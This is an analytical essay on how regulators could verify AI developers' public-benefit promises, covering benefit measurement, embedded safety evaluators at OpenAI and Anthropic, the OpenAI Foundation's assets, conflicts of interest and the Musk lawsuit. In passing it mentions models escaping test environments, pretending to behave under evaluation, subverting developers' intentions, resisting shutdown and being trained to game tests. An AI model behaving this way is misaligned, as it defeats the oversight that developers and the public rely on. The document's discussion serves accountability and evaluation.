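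The auditor would have to find evidence for the 60 percent, since the company would benefit from a lower figure. Useful evidence would include marketing budgets, internal forecasts of how many free users will start paying, and the size of the free service before the plan existed. Each ten-point reduction in the figure raises the additional cost by $3 million, so if the company would have given away only half the accounts, the additional cost would be $15 million.

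The $12 million measures what the company gave up, but its charter promises a benefit to other people. To estimate what users gain, economists sometimes ask people how much money they would accept to go without a service for a year, and then pay some of them to do it. If the average answer were $150, the 400,000 additional users would gain $60 million. But if half of those users could have used a rival's free chatbot, and this company's chatbot were worth only $20 a year more to them, the total would fall to $34 million.

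| Method | Calculation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| List price | 1 million × $200 | $200 million |
| Marginal cost | 1 million × $30 | $30 million |
| Marginal cost, additional users only | 400,000 × $30 | $12 million |
| Users' gain, additional users only | 400,000 × $150 | $60 million |
| The same, when half have a free rival | 200,000 × $150 + 200,000 × $20 | $34 million |
| Users' gain if the average answer is $500 | 400,000 × $500 | $200 million |

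In the last row the total matches the company's original claim, but only by coincidence.

Cost is easier to verify than the users' gain, because an auditor can work it out from the accounts. But, as with hospital reporting, greater efficiency makes the benefit look smaller. If better chips halved the marginal cost, the $12 million would drop to $6 million while users received the same service. The users' gain is closer to what the charter promises, but it is easier to manipulate through the wording of a survey. It also favours the rich, because a lawyer would demand far more money than a subsistence farmer to give up a chatbot that helps them both equally. A regulator could publish both figures and attach any penalty to the number of additional users, since both calculations depend on that number and neither chip prices nor surveys can change it.

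### What OpenAI's critics asked it to disclose

The coalition Not For Private Gain has written the most detailed list of what a leading developer should report. It asked OpenAI to cover eight topics in its first annual report on its mission.

| What OpenAI should disclose | Records that would help | Could a regulator verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a "safety and security" decision | The contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group | Yes |
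| When and how the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has used its authority | Minutes, formal requests, release dates | Mostly |
| The staff, money and technology the SSC has | Payroll, budgets, system permissions | Yes |
| How the SSC learned of safety incidents, and what it did | Incident logs and the committee's briefing papers | Mostly |
| How directors who sit on both boards handle their divided loyalties | Training records, minutes, contracts with lawyers | Partly |
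| How OpenAI would carry out its promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it | Internal plans, if there are any | Partly |
| Whether the nonprofit's powers would survive a public share sale | Draft charter and contracts | Yes |
| How the board decides which directors are independent | The written standard, committee lists, business ties | Mostly |

Under the second topic, the coalition wants to know whether the SSC took part in the decisions that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A regulator could answer both questions from the committee's papers. The reasons behind a decision are harder to find, because minutes are often short and lawyers often edit them.

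To check incident reporting, a regulator would compare the engineers' log with the committee's papers. If the log for June listed four escapes from a test environment and the papers mentioned one, the regulator would know that three had not been reported to the directors. An incident that nobody wrote down would be missing from both. On divided loyalties, a regulator can confirm that a director attended the annual training and that the nonprofit has its own lawyers, but it can't know what the director was thinking during a vote. OpenAI has never had to act on its promise to help a safer rival, so a regulator could check only whether the company has written down how it would recognise such a rival and what it would then do.

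All eight topics concern process. The SSC's use of its authority comes closest to a result, since a delayed model is something the committee actually changed. If OpenAI answered every question fully, the public would learn a great deal about whether the nonprofit controls the company but almost nothing about whether anyone is better off. The focus on control is fair, since the coalition wrote the list to test it, and the coalition separately asks OpenAI to explain whether the Foundation's grants are going out fast enough and to the right causes. But the California Attorney General's memorandum requires reports that demonstrate progress toward the mission. For that, OpenAI would need a ninth item that lists the benefits it claimed beside what happened.

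### What auditors would need

Anthropic has set out four conditions for outside evaluators of advanced models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators need the expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, for example because a model is pretending to behave. They must also be financially and operationally independent of the company, have access to the model's training and safeguards as well as the model itself, and be free to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that independence includes owning no shares in the company.

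Until recently, people could only guess how much outside checking an AI developer would tolerate. Three arrangements in 2026 give some evidence. In each, outside researchers worked inside the company as "embedded" assessors of safety, not public benefit.

| | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November | METR at Anthropic, from October |
|---|---|---|---|
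| People | One from each group, accompanied on site | Six, for four months | Six, with office space and company computers |
| Staff they can question | Some technical staff | Those OpenAI has approved; others once OpenAI knows | Employees generally, except on a few closed subjects |
| Publication | A broad summary only | Two reports, which OpenAI can redact | Findings the company cannot veto, with narrow redactions |
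| Can they discuss the redactions? | No | Yes, including how they limit the conclusions | Yes, including whether they were justified |

The summer pilot was the most restricted. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and that OpenAI received a 61-page report that the public has not seen. The terms had improved by November. UA.News's *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch story, reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical feasibility reasons, but has agreed not to hide data just because it looks bad.

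Apollo's assignment is also a good model for a benefit audit. Apollo will test four claims that could each turn out to be false, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. OpenAI has agreed to provide specific records for the first stage, and Apollo will report both the questions it could assess and those it could not. A benefit plan with claims this definite would be fairly easy to audit.

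The conversations with staff are a weaker point. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow access and that none of them can read Slack, where employees talk to each other. In September Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

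That reply is reasonable for a first attempt, and no law required OpenAI to make one. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what a state certifier would be checking. He also reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with an outside group. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may make other employees wary of talking, so a state that wanted frank interviews would probably have to protect the employees who took part.

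Benefit auditors would need somewhat different evidence from safety assessors. They would have to see marketing forecasts, cost accounts and samples of how people use the product, but not the details of a model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR. METR also has no access to customer data, so the usage samples would have to be anonymous or come from a panel of users who had agreed to take part.

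They would sometimes also need training data. John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, said outsiders need this data to tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on a particular test, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. His example was a test of whether models resist being shut down, but the same would be true of a medical exam that a company cited as proof that its model is useful to clinics.

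Confidentiality is the easier problem to solve if a regulator is involved. In the private arrangements, a redaction hides the evidence from everyone outside the company except the assessors. A regulator could receive the full report under a duty of secrecy and publish a shorter version, noting what it removed and why. METR also works for Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic keeps the METR team it works with apart from METR's other researchers. A state could require the same separation of any auditor.

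Independence from fees is harder to secure. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which help with individuals but do less about the relationship between the organisations. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and he thinks it closely resembles contract work. Such work may be very good, but it would be a poor basis for a certificate.

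The simplest way to keep auditors independent is for the regulator to collect a fee from every developer, choose the auditors itself and rotate them, so that developers can't reward a lenient auditor with more business. Rotation might be impractical for safety claims, because few groups can assess the most advanced models and METR already works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. It would be much easier for benefit claims, because thousands of health economists and education researchers know how to compare clinics or schools.

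Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for the state and a bank cannot dismiss them. OpenAI has linked its programme to its commitment to independent assessment in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but the Accord is voluntary. The 2026 arrangements are good evidence that outsiders can work inside an AI laboratory without halting its work, but weaker evidence of how a laboratory would treat an auditor it had not chosen.

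### Who decides what counts as good

Better auditors would not satisfy people who object to certification itself. Suppose one developer gives its chatbot to 50 million people, while another keeps its best model off the market for a year and lends it to malaria researchers. The first company easily scores higher if the regulator measures people reached, but the second might if it measures deaths prevented. Choosing the indicator therefore means choosing between two ideas of what is good, and people who disagree about them have no reason to defer to a state official.

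The usual reply is that the regulator need not choose. Each company would write its own plan, and the regulator would check only whether the claims were specific enough to be proved false and whether the company had delivered them. Similarly, a judge can order a sculptor to finish a statue under contract without thinking it beautiful. The malaria company and the chatbot company could then both earn certificates, for different benefits.

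I find no better reply to the objection, but it depends on companies continuing to promise something worth checking, and OpenAI's recent documents give some reason to doubt that they will. Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with its Frontier Governance Framework, the one that California can enforce. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with outsiders to test its models and safeguards, but under the enforceable one it "may solicit and obtain input". The Preparedness Framework also applies to models that OpenAI uses internally, and the enforceable one mostly does not. Promises can also become vaguer for reasons other than fear of penalties. Index.vn describes a similar change between OpenAI's 2018 Charter and its 2026 principles, in which phrases like "we commit" gave way to suggestions for the whole industry, even though breaking the newer principles carries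 no fines.

Companies also have good reasons to change their plans. When OpenAI applied for tax exemption in 2016, it told the Internal Revenue Service that it would train an agent to solve many different games and try to build a robot for housework, according to TRT World. It also intended to make its research freely available and did not plan to help develop commercial products. Holding OpenAI to the robot plan would have helped nobody, but many people think it should have been held to its plans to share its research and stay out of commercial products. A regulator could allow revisions if the company published its reasons and the changes applied only to future years, so that no company could rewrite a target after missing it.

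A company could still promise very little. If the regulator rejected a plan for lack of ambition, it would again be applying its own values, though other people could do some of the judging. A withdrawn California initiative proposed doing this through a yearly competition for better plans. The intended beneficiaries could also comment before the company filed its plan. OpenAI tried something similar in 2025, when it convened a commission to gather views on its philanthropy. Community leaders and frontline workers took part, according to OpenAI. The commission's advice, which included consulting communities about how AI affects them, was not binding.

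A pass-or-fail certificate would make the problem worse. A developer that promised to connect 50 clinics and connected all of them would get its certificate, while one that promised 500 and connected 400 would not. If the regulator published each promise beside its result, anyone could see that the developer without the certificate had connected eight times as many clinics.

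## How a regulator could check the use of assets

Money is easier to trace than benefit, but a regulator can object to how an organisation uses its money only if the law requires the money to be used for a particular purpose. The law requires this of a charity like the OpenAI Foundation but not of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, which may pay out its profits as dividends.

A charity must use its property for its own purpose, not for another good purpose. California's Supreme Court said this in a 1964 case about a college of osteopathic medicine. San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from 27 California foundations and nonprofits, relied on that case to ask Attorney General Bonta to protect OpenAI's assets.

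A public benefit corporation (PBC) owns its patents, computers and cash, and its directors may use them for anything they can defend as a fair balance of interests. A regulator could ask Anthropic whether its spending fits its promise, but no use of its money is off limits merely because the company is a PBC. One exception is Anthropic's voluntary pledge of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. At the price of its share sale, that stock would be worth about $55 billion, and anyone could check whether the fund had received it.

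OpenAI is harder to classify because a charity owns part of its public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argued that the nonprofit's charitable assets were principally its equity in the for-profit business. The coalition's letter had counted OpenAI's technology as a charitable asset too. If OpenAI is right, an attorney general can ask what the Foundation's shares are worth and what it does with them, but the data centres and models belong to a company that need not use them for charity. Under the coalition's view, charity law would cover every important use of the technology.

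### Locks and caps

California's Attorney General can question a charity's officers under oath about whether the charity is carrying out its purposes. OpenAI's lawyers say that paying staff and investors through a for-profit subsidiary does not breach the federal tax rule against private gain from a charity. They point to the Mozilla Foundation, which has long owned the company behind the Firefox browser.

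British community interest companies (CICs) can have shareholders, but the law keeps most of a CIC's value from going to them. Under the asset lock, a CIC may transfer property for less than its market value only if the transfer benefits the community, or if the recipient is a charity or another CIC that its articles name or the Regulator approves. When a CIC closes, it pays its debts and returns the shareholders' original capital, and the rest goes to a charity or another CIC that meets the same condition.

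CICs also have a dividend cap of 35 percent of distributable profits, so a CIC with £10 million of such profits could pay its shareholders at most £3.5 million. An auditor can check the cap from the accounts in an afternoon. Neither the lock nor the cap limits salaries, so a checker would still have to look at pay.

Until 2025 OpenAI had a much looser limit, which capped early investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Its lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the structure, and that the money OpenAI did raise depended on changing it. This is a serious argument against putting a British lock on an AI developer. But investors who can press for uncapped shares will do so, and OpenAI had raised billions of dollars under the cap.

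### The health insurers of the 1990s

The best precedent for checking a charity's move into business is the case of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer. In January 1993 it transferred most of its managed care business to WellPoint, a for-profit subsidiary. It at first argued that it owed the public nothing because it had remained a nonprofit. Under pressure from the Attorney General and the state department that regulated health plans, it agreed to fund two independent foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, with stock and cash worth more than $3 billion.

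Health Net, another large Californian insurer, had to set up the California Wellness Foundation in the same way when it became a for-profit company. The San Francisco Foundation letter counts more than 60 new foundations from conversions of this kind, with initial funding of about $10 billion.

In 1996 California's legislature wrote the practice into law for health care. A nonprofit that wanted to convert then needed public input, an independent assessment of its assets' fair market value and the Attorney General's written consent.

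OpenAI's lawyers replied that the statute covers only health facilities, and that OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting because it would keep control of the business. They were right about the statute, but their second argument is weaker because Blue Cross also kept control of WellPoint at first and still ended up paying. A charity in any field must get a fair price when it sells its property, and the 1996 law mainly made the state check the price before the sale.

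The insurers' foundations were independent of the companies whose stock they received, whereas the OpenAI Foundation shares most of its directors with OpenAI Group. Two of the insurers' foundations, the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation, signed the 2025 letter. Robert Ross, a former head of the Endowment, was advising OpenAI on its philanthropy at the time.

### Was 26 percent a fair price?

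When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the Foundation's stake of about 26 percent was worth about $130 billion, which valued the whole company at $500 billion. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings wanted the nonprofit to be treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. Her announcement gives no figures from Moelis, the bank that advised her office, so outsiders cannot follow the reasoning.

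Critics suspected that the nonprofit should get more, partly because of a rival offer. In February 2025 Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which was 62 percent of OpenAI's last valuation of $157 billion. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a sham by a competitor and said it was irrelevant because control was not for sale. By the end of March a new funding round had valued OpenAI at $300 billion, so the bid equaled about a third of the company's value. That is still more than the Foundation's 26 percent stake, but Musk was bidding for control, which usually costs extra and which the Foundation kept.

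The other reason was the profit cap, which had entitled the nonprofit to everything above the investors' limits. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion with a cap of 100 times that amount, and so were owed the first $1 trillion paid to owners. This simplified example leaves out the nonprofit's smaller capped stake and any later rights to shares.

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent |
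|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with its 26 percent stake below about $1.35 trillion, and better with the cap above that. The fair price therefore depends on how likely OpenAI is to become enormously successful. Someone who took OpenAI's predictions about artificial general intelligence seriously should have wanted a lot in exchange for giving up the cap. Not For Private Gain regrets the loss of the cap because it would have limited investors' influence if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful, but accepts that the nonprofit gained a large stake that lets it start spending sooner. A regulator could not find one correct figure, but it could publish the scenarios its adviser used and the probability the adviser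 gave to each, so that others could challenge them.

The Foundation reported in its tax filing that its interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was equity, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to shares. These rights are presumably the warrant that OpenAI announced at the restructuring, which pays out only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A regulator should treat the $26.8 billion with some caution, since it comes from a model of what might happen by 2040.

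### How a stake shrinks

OpenAI will probably have to keep selling new shares. It expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. Each sale reduces the Foundation's percentage stake unless it buys a proportional share of the new stock.

Suppose a company has 9 billion shares worth $100 each, and a foundation owns 2.34 billion of them, or 26 percent. The company issues 1 billion new shares, one ninth of the existing total. The foundation still has 2.34 billion shares, now out of 10 billion, so its stake drops to 23.4 percent. Whether it has lost any money depends on what the buyers paid:

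| Price of each new share | Company's value afterwards | Foundation's percentage | Value of the foundation's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1 trillion | 23.4 | $234 billion |
| $50 | $950 billion | 23.4 | $222.3 billion |
| Nothing | $900 billion | 23.4 | $210.6 billion |

If the shares sell at full price, the foundation is as rich as before, because it owns a smaller part of a company with more cash. If they sell at half price, it loses $11.7 billion. A regulator that checked only the foundation's percentage would treat all three cases alike, so it should also check the price and who received the shares. Voting control need not change in any of these cases, because a separate class of OpenAI shares appoints the directors.

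OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that if all of that money bought new stock, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3 percent, worth about $190 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that would-be investors have since suggested a valuation of $1.2 trillion. Issuing new stock worth one ninth of that valuation would raise about $133 billion, a little less than half of the expected shortfall.

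OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies each give the federal government 5 percent of their equity, but it has not said whose shares it would use. If it issued new shares, all existing stakes would shrink proportionally, and the Foundation's would fall from 26 percent to 24.7 percent. If the shares came from the Foundation, its stake would fall to 21 percent and the other investors would keep theirs. At a company value of $852 billion, the Foundation would lose about $11 billion in the first case and about $43 billion in the second.

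### What the Foundation has spent

The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, EconoTimes reports. That was more than five times what it gave in 2024, but about $1 for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. The comparison with its holdings is a bit unfair, because it had owned the shares in their new form for only two months.

The Foundation's spending has sped up since. In May 2026 it committed $250 million to studying AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* (2026). A regulator checking the Foundation's March pledge of $1 billion within a year would have to decide whether to count approvals, which already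 meet the pledge, or payments.

A regulator could also ask whether $1 billion is enough. Federal tax law requires private foundations to distribute about 5 percent of their investment assets each year, which on $167 billion would be about $8.4 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it is a public charity. Its directors can also say that its shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell and that hurried grants waste money. But Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's leaders expect artificial general intelligence very soon, so money meant to prepare the world for it should be spent early.

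A checker should also ask whether the Foundation is paying for things that the company would otherwise have bought. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed from their businesses. If OpenAI Group had given $100 million, all its shareholders would have shared the cost, and the Foundation, with its 26 percent stake, would have borne $26 million. When the Foundation gives the same sum, it bears all $100 million.

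### Four things to examine inside the company

Under the Delaware terms, the Foundation must have access to OpenAI Group's research, intellectual property, models and employees. California's memorandum requires the company to provide staff and resources free of charge under a Support and Services Agreement. OpenAI has not published that agreement, so an outsider can't compare what the Foundation receives with what it is owed. A regulator could, and it could use the same records to look for value leaking out of the company:

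| Resource | What could go wrong | Records to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | The company licenses a model cheaply to an insider's business, or keeps it from the Foundation | Licences, access logs, prices charged to similar customers |
| Computing resources | The Foundation pays for computing that it should get free, or its projects wait behind paying customers | Allocation records, invoices, waiting times |
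| Staff time | The company's staff are too busy to help, or the Foundation's staff do the company's public relations | Time sheets, job descriptions, requests for help |
| Contracts with directors' companies | The company pays too much, or sells too cheaply | Competing bids, minutes, lists of directors' holdings |

Staff time is probably the easiest to check. If the agreement entitled the Foundation to ten engineers and the time sheets showed two, a regulator could identify the shortfall without having to define public benefit. Intellectual property is harder to check because nothing quite like an unreleased model is on sale, so a fair price for one is largely guesswork.

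The largest sums are in OpenAI's contracts with suppliers. The company plans to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, far more than the Foundation's grants. Suppose OpenAI Group paid a supplier $1 billion more than a fair price, and an OpenAI Group director owned 5 percent of the supplier. The director would gain about $50 million, while the Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI would lose about $260 million in value. A regulator that read only the Foundation's accounts would see nothing wrong, because the Foundation itself would not have paid an insider.

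### Cerebras, Helion and Sierra

Sam Altman holds more than $2 billion in companies that have done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Three cases show what a regulator would need to find out.

The *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the AI chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the California memorandum, and that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held Cerebras shares. When OpenAI announced the partnership in January 2026, it said it wanted very fast computing to make its products respond more quickly. That is a plausible reason, but a regulator would still want to know what other suppliers had offered and who approved the price.

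Altman has a stake worth about $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a nuclear fusion reactor. He proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in a funding round that would have valued Helion at $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Helion was behind on its technical promises and short of cash. Altman took no part in the formal decision, but his push for the investment made some employees uneasy.

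The two companies have also discussed OpenAI buying an eighth of Helion's future electricity. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* reports that Altman left Helion's board to make that easier and said he would "still be recused from negotiations" because of his shares. Recusal, the standard remedy, keeps an interested person out of the room when others vote, but it does much less to limit a chief executive's influence when he first suggests a deal to people whose careers depend on him. A checker should ask who first proposed a contract as well as who approved it.

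Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, is also chief executive of Sierra, which buys access to OpenAI's models to build chatbots. The risk is that OpenAI gives Sierra a discount or early access that Sierra's competitors do not get. A regulator could check for this by comparing Sierra's terms with OpenAI's price list and its terms for similar customers.

OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in 2025 that the company had adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline after Altman's brief dismissal in 2023. Outlook Business reports that Altman denies wrongdoing and says he follows corporate conflict-of-interest rules. None of the three deals is evidence of an unfair price. But Business Today notes that OpenAI never published the details of its safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell whether it followed them.

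If OpenAI overpaid a company Altman had invested in, he would gain a good deal and lose very little. He has no direct equity in OpenAI and earned $66,000 there in 2024, though he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through the startup investor Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Brockman has an OpenAI stake of about $30 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026), so he would share in the loss. That gives him a reason to bargain hard with suppliers, but not to put the mission before the share price.

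Not For Private Gain found in September that six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial links to OpenAI or its market. The restructuring agreements let OpenAI Group's board decide which outside interests compromise a director's independence. A regulator would do better to decide this itself and to require a register of directors' holdings. In May 2026, reporters got a list of Altman's investments because it appeared as evidence in a private lawsuit.

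### Musk v. Altman

That lawsuit was the most direct attempt so far to enforce OpenAI's founding promise. Musk helped start OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit into a moneymaking business. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning they had made gains it would be unfair to let them keep, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

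OpenAI argued that Musk's donations came without conditions. This matters because a donor's hopes alone do not create a charitable trust. A charity can use a gift to its general funds for any of its stated purposes, while a gift made on agreed conditions may restrict the charity further. OpenAI also said that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Any harm had occurred before the cut-off dates, which fell in 2021 or 2022 depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claim against Microsoft too. The verdict form in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) shows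 that the jurors never reached the question of whether anyone had broken a trust, so OpenAI won without a court finding that it had kept its promise.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The status of that appeal is unclear. xAI's separate appeal there against OpenAI concerns trade secrets.

The case leaves some room for donors to enforce a charity's promise, since the claim got to trial. But a donor has to sue within a few years, and a charity can drift from its purpose so slowly that no single year seems to warrant a lawsuit. Donors may also have mixed motives. Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI, and in 2018 he proposed taking control of OpenAI himself or folding it into Tesla. A regulator that checked the assets every year would not depend on a wealthy donor with a grievance to sue in time.

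People without Musk's donations have even less chance of succeeding in court. California allows a private person to sue over a charity in the state's name if the Attorney General agrees. Musk applied for this permission, known as relator status, but Attorney General Rob Bonta's office refused in April 2025, which left enforcement of California's charity law to the office itself. The Attorney General has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so the state could probably still challenge OpenAI's 2019 transfer of assets to its for-profit arm until 2029. OpenAI's lawyers say the nonprofit received fair value for those assets, based on an independent valuation that its board had requested. To test that claim, a state would begin by asking for the valuation.

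## How certification would fit with directors' duties and other states' law

Charity law lets California's Attorney General ask OpenAI's nonprofit for the valuation behind its 2019 transfer of assets. The Attorney General has no similar power over a public benefit corporation (PBC), so a state that wanted to certify one would need a new statute. That statute could conflict with the law of Delaware, where both OpenAI Group and Anthropic are chartered, and with the US Constitution, which limits what one state can demand of companies that operate nationwide.

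Suppose a California commission reviews a benefit plan in which a Delaware PBC based in San Francisco promises free medical software to 50 rural clinics. The directors have no conflicts of interest, have consulted doctors and accountants, and think the plan is sound. The commission rejects it as far too small for a company that promises to benefit humanity. The legal effect depends on what the commission orders next.

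### Orders about conduct and orders about judgment

The commission might forbid the company to sell its next model to Californians until the model passes certain tests. If the order is valid, the directors have to obey it, just as they must obey wage laws and fire codes. Delaware charters companies only for lawful business. Section 365, which protects directors who balance profit against a public benefit, does not let them break another state's law.

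California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack seeks orders of this kind. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. A judge who accepted that argument would weigh public benefit only to decide what OpenAI may do to outsiders, and OpenAI's charter would not affect that decision.

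The commission might instead order the directors to rank the mission above profit, or to read their charter as requiring at least 500 clinics. Either order would govern how directors weigh interests, and so would concern relations among the company, its directors and its stockholders. The internal affairs doctrine leaves those relations to the chartering state.

Many orders would fall between these two. An order to connect 500 clinics regulates conduct, but the commission could base it only on the company's charter, because no law requires other companies to connect clinics. The company would argue that California was in effect enforcing a director's duty.

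California could reply that it is holding the company to a promise made to the public, and that the doctrine does not cover outsiders' rights. Delaware's courts accept that limit. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes a Court of Chancery ruling that a stockholder's right to inspect company records is a core internal matter, unlike the rights of third parties. Delaware's PBC statute also helps California's argument a little. It gives a benefit's intended recipients no claim against the directors, so a state that gave them a claim against the company would be adding a rule where Delaware has none.

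### What the courts have said about internal affairs

American courts developed the internal affairs doctrine in the 1860s, when most companies operated only in the state that chartered them, according to *Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), a student-written note in the *Harvard Law Review*. The doctrine survived the growth of national companies largely because it is simple, since a company with offices in 50 states has one set of rules for its directors.

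The US Supreme Court has discussed the internal affairs doctrine in detail only twice. In *Edgar v. Mite Corporation* (1982), Justice White considered an Illinois law on takeover bids that covered some companies chartered elsewhere if Illinois residents held at least 10 percent of their shares. Illinois argued that the law regulated internal affairs, but the Court disagreed, because a takeover bid is an outsider's offer to buy stock from shareholders, and because Illinois had no legitimate interest in regulating the internal affairs of companies it had not chartered.

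Five years later, in *CTS Corporation v. Dynamics Corporation of America*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Indiana takeover law that applied only to companies chartered in Indiana. Together the two cases strongly support a state's authority over the companies it charters, but they do not establish that the Constitution forbids other states from interfering.

The Delaware Supreme Court went further in *McDermott Inc. v. Lewis* (1987), where it applied Panama's law to a Panamanian company and described the internal affairs doctrine as having "important federal constitutional underpinnings". The court relied on that view in 2005, when Delaware law conflicted directly with California's.

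The dispute concerned a merger that Examen, a Delaware company, had agreed to. VantagePoint, an investment firm, held 83.4 percent of Examen's preferred stock but about 13.5 percent of all the votes. Under Delaware law, all stockholders voted together, so VantagePoint could not stop the merger. Under California law, the preferred stockholders would have voted separately, and VantagePoint could have blocked it alone. Justice Holland (2005), in *Vantagepoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc*, ruled that Delaware law applied. He reasoned that directors have a right to know which law will apply to their actions, and stockholders have a right to know the standards by which they can hold directors to account.

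VantagePoint argued that California's rule only added to the protection Delaware's rule gave. The Court of Chancery rejected this argument because nobody could count the votes under both rules at once, and because California's statute expressly displaced the law of the state that chartered the company.

A certification order would create a much less direct conflict. If California ordered directors to reach 500 clinics, they could comply without breaching section 365, since spending more on the mission would easily count as a decision that a person of sound judgment might approve. Delaware gives directors so much freedom that they can usually meet a second state's requirements as well.

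OpenAI Group is a partial exception because its charter requires directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions. A commission that told them to weigh jobs or tax revenue in such a decision might be asking them to violate the charter, unless they could present those factors as part of the mission.

### California's attempts to reach Delaware companies

Section 2115 of the California Corporations Code, the statute in the Examen case, applies parts of California's company law to some companies chartered elsewhere. These parts include the standard of care for directors, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher. The section covers a company only if people with California addresses hold more than half of its voting stock and the percentages of its property, payroll and sales located in California average more than 50.

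The statute probably would not apply to the leading AI developers. A company with 30 percent of its property, 80 percent of its payroll and 15 percent of its sales in California would average about 42 percent. Anthropic is exempt in any case, because the statute excludes companies listed on the Nasdaq.

California's courts have not settled whether section 2115 is valid. In 1982 a state appeals court applied it to a Utah company. The California Supreme Court later cited *McDermott* with approval, and in 2003 another panel of the appeals court questioned the 1982 decision. Even so, a California lawyer writing on JD Supra is not convinced that the state's courts would follow the *VantagePoint* ruling.

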